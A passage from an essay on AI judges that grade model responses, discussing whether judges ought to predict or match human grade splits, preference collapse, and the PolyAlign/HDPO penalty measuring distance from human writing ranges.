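A judge can predict how people will grade without grading as they do. It might apply the Model Spec and give a probability of 0.99 that A follows the rules better than B. Asked a separate question, it might correctly predict that 40% of people prefer B. These answers don't conflict, and from them the developer can learn which response the standard favors and roughly how many people would disagree.

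Of the three demands, the easiest to defend is that a judge predict how people's grades will split. Anyone who wants the judge to stand in for people needs this, since a judge can't knowingly reproduce a split it can't predict. Those who prefer a published standard lose nothing by it and learn where the standard is unpopular. OpenAI had to survey 1,000 people to find that out. Li and colleagues' work suggests that judges can learn to estimate vote shares, although theirs learned from simulated personas and still made large errors. A judge that predicts well might still ignore its prediction when it grades, so developers would have to test its predictions and its grades separately.

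The case for making the judge's grades themselves match people's is narrower. It is strong when the developer trains on the grades as if they were vote shares on a question of value, but weak when the grade records whether a sum is correct or a rule was broken.

A judge can match the distribution of people's grades, or predict those grades well, without guaranteeing anything about the policy. Preference collapse can remove a minority's view even when the labels are accurate. Conversely, a judge with extremely lopsided grades can produce a policy that presents both positions. Many of the participants' criteria for a question about universal basic income called for arguments on both sides. A judge that applied such a criterion might give 0.99 to every balanced response over every one-sided one, and the policy would then present both each time.

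It also isn't clear what "reflect" should mean. Suppose 60% of users want A and 40% want B, and the policy can't tell which kind of user it has. Always writing A satisfies more users than copying the 60/40 split does (60% against 52%), but the users who want B never get it. A policy that asks the user, or covers both options, could do better than either. OpenAI suggests future work might define several defaults for people with different values. That would help when users disagree about how the assistant should treat them, but it wouldn't settle disagreements about what the assistant should do to other people, such as whether it should write propaganda aimed at them.

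PolyAlign pursues the third demand most directly, but its target is the way people write, not what they prefer to read. For each feature of a response, such as its length, the researchers find the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of human responses in the same setting. If the range runs from l to u and the response has the value z, its distance from human writing on that feature is

(max(0, l − z) + max(0, z − u)) / s,

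where s is a scaling factor. They average this over all the features and train a model to estimate the result, which HDPO uses as its penalty. A response inside every range has a distance of zero. A policy that always wrote the same sentence could therefore have a distance of zero as well, provided that the sentence was typical. The penalty keeps each response within the human range without asking the policy to vary as people do, which may be why HDPO did worse than simpler training when the researchers compared whole distributions.
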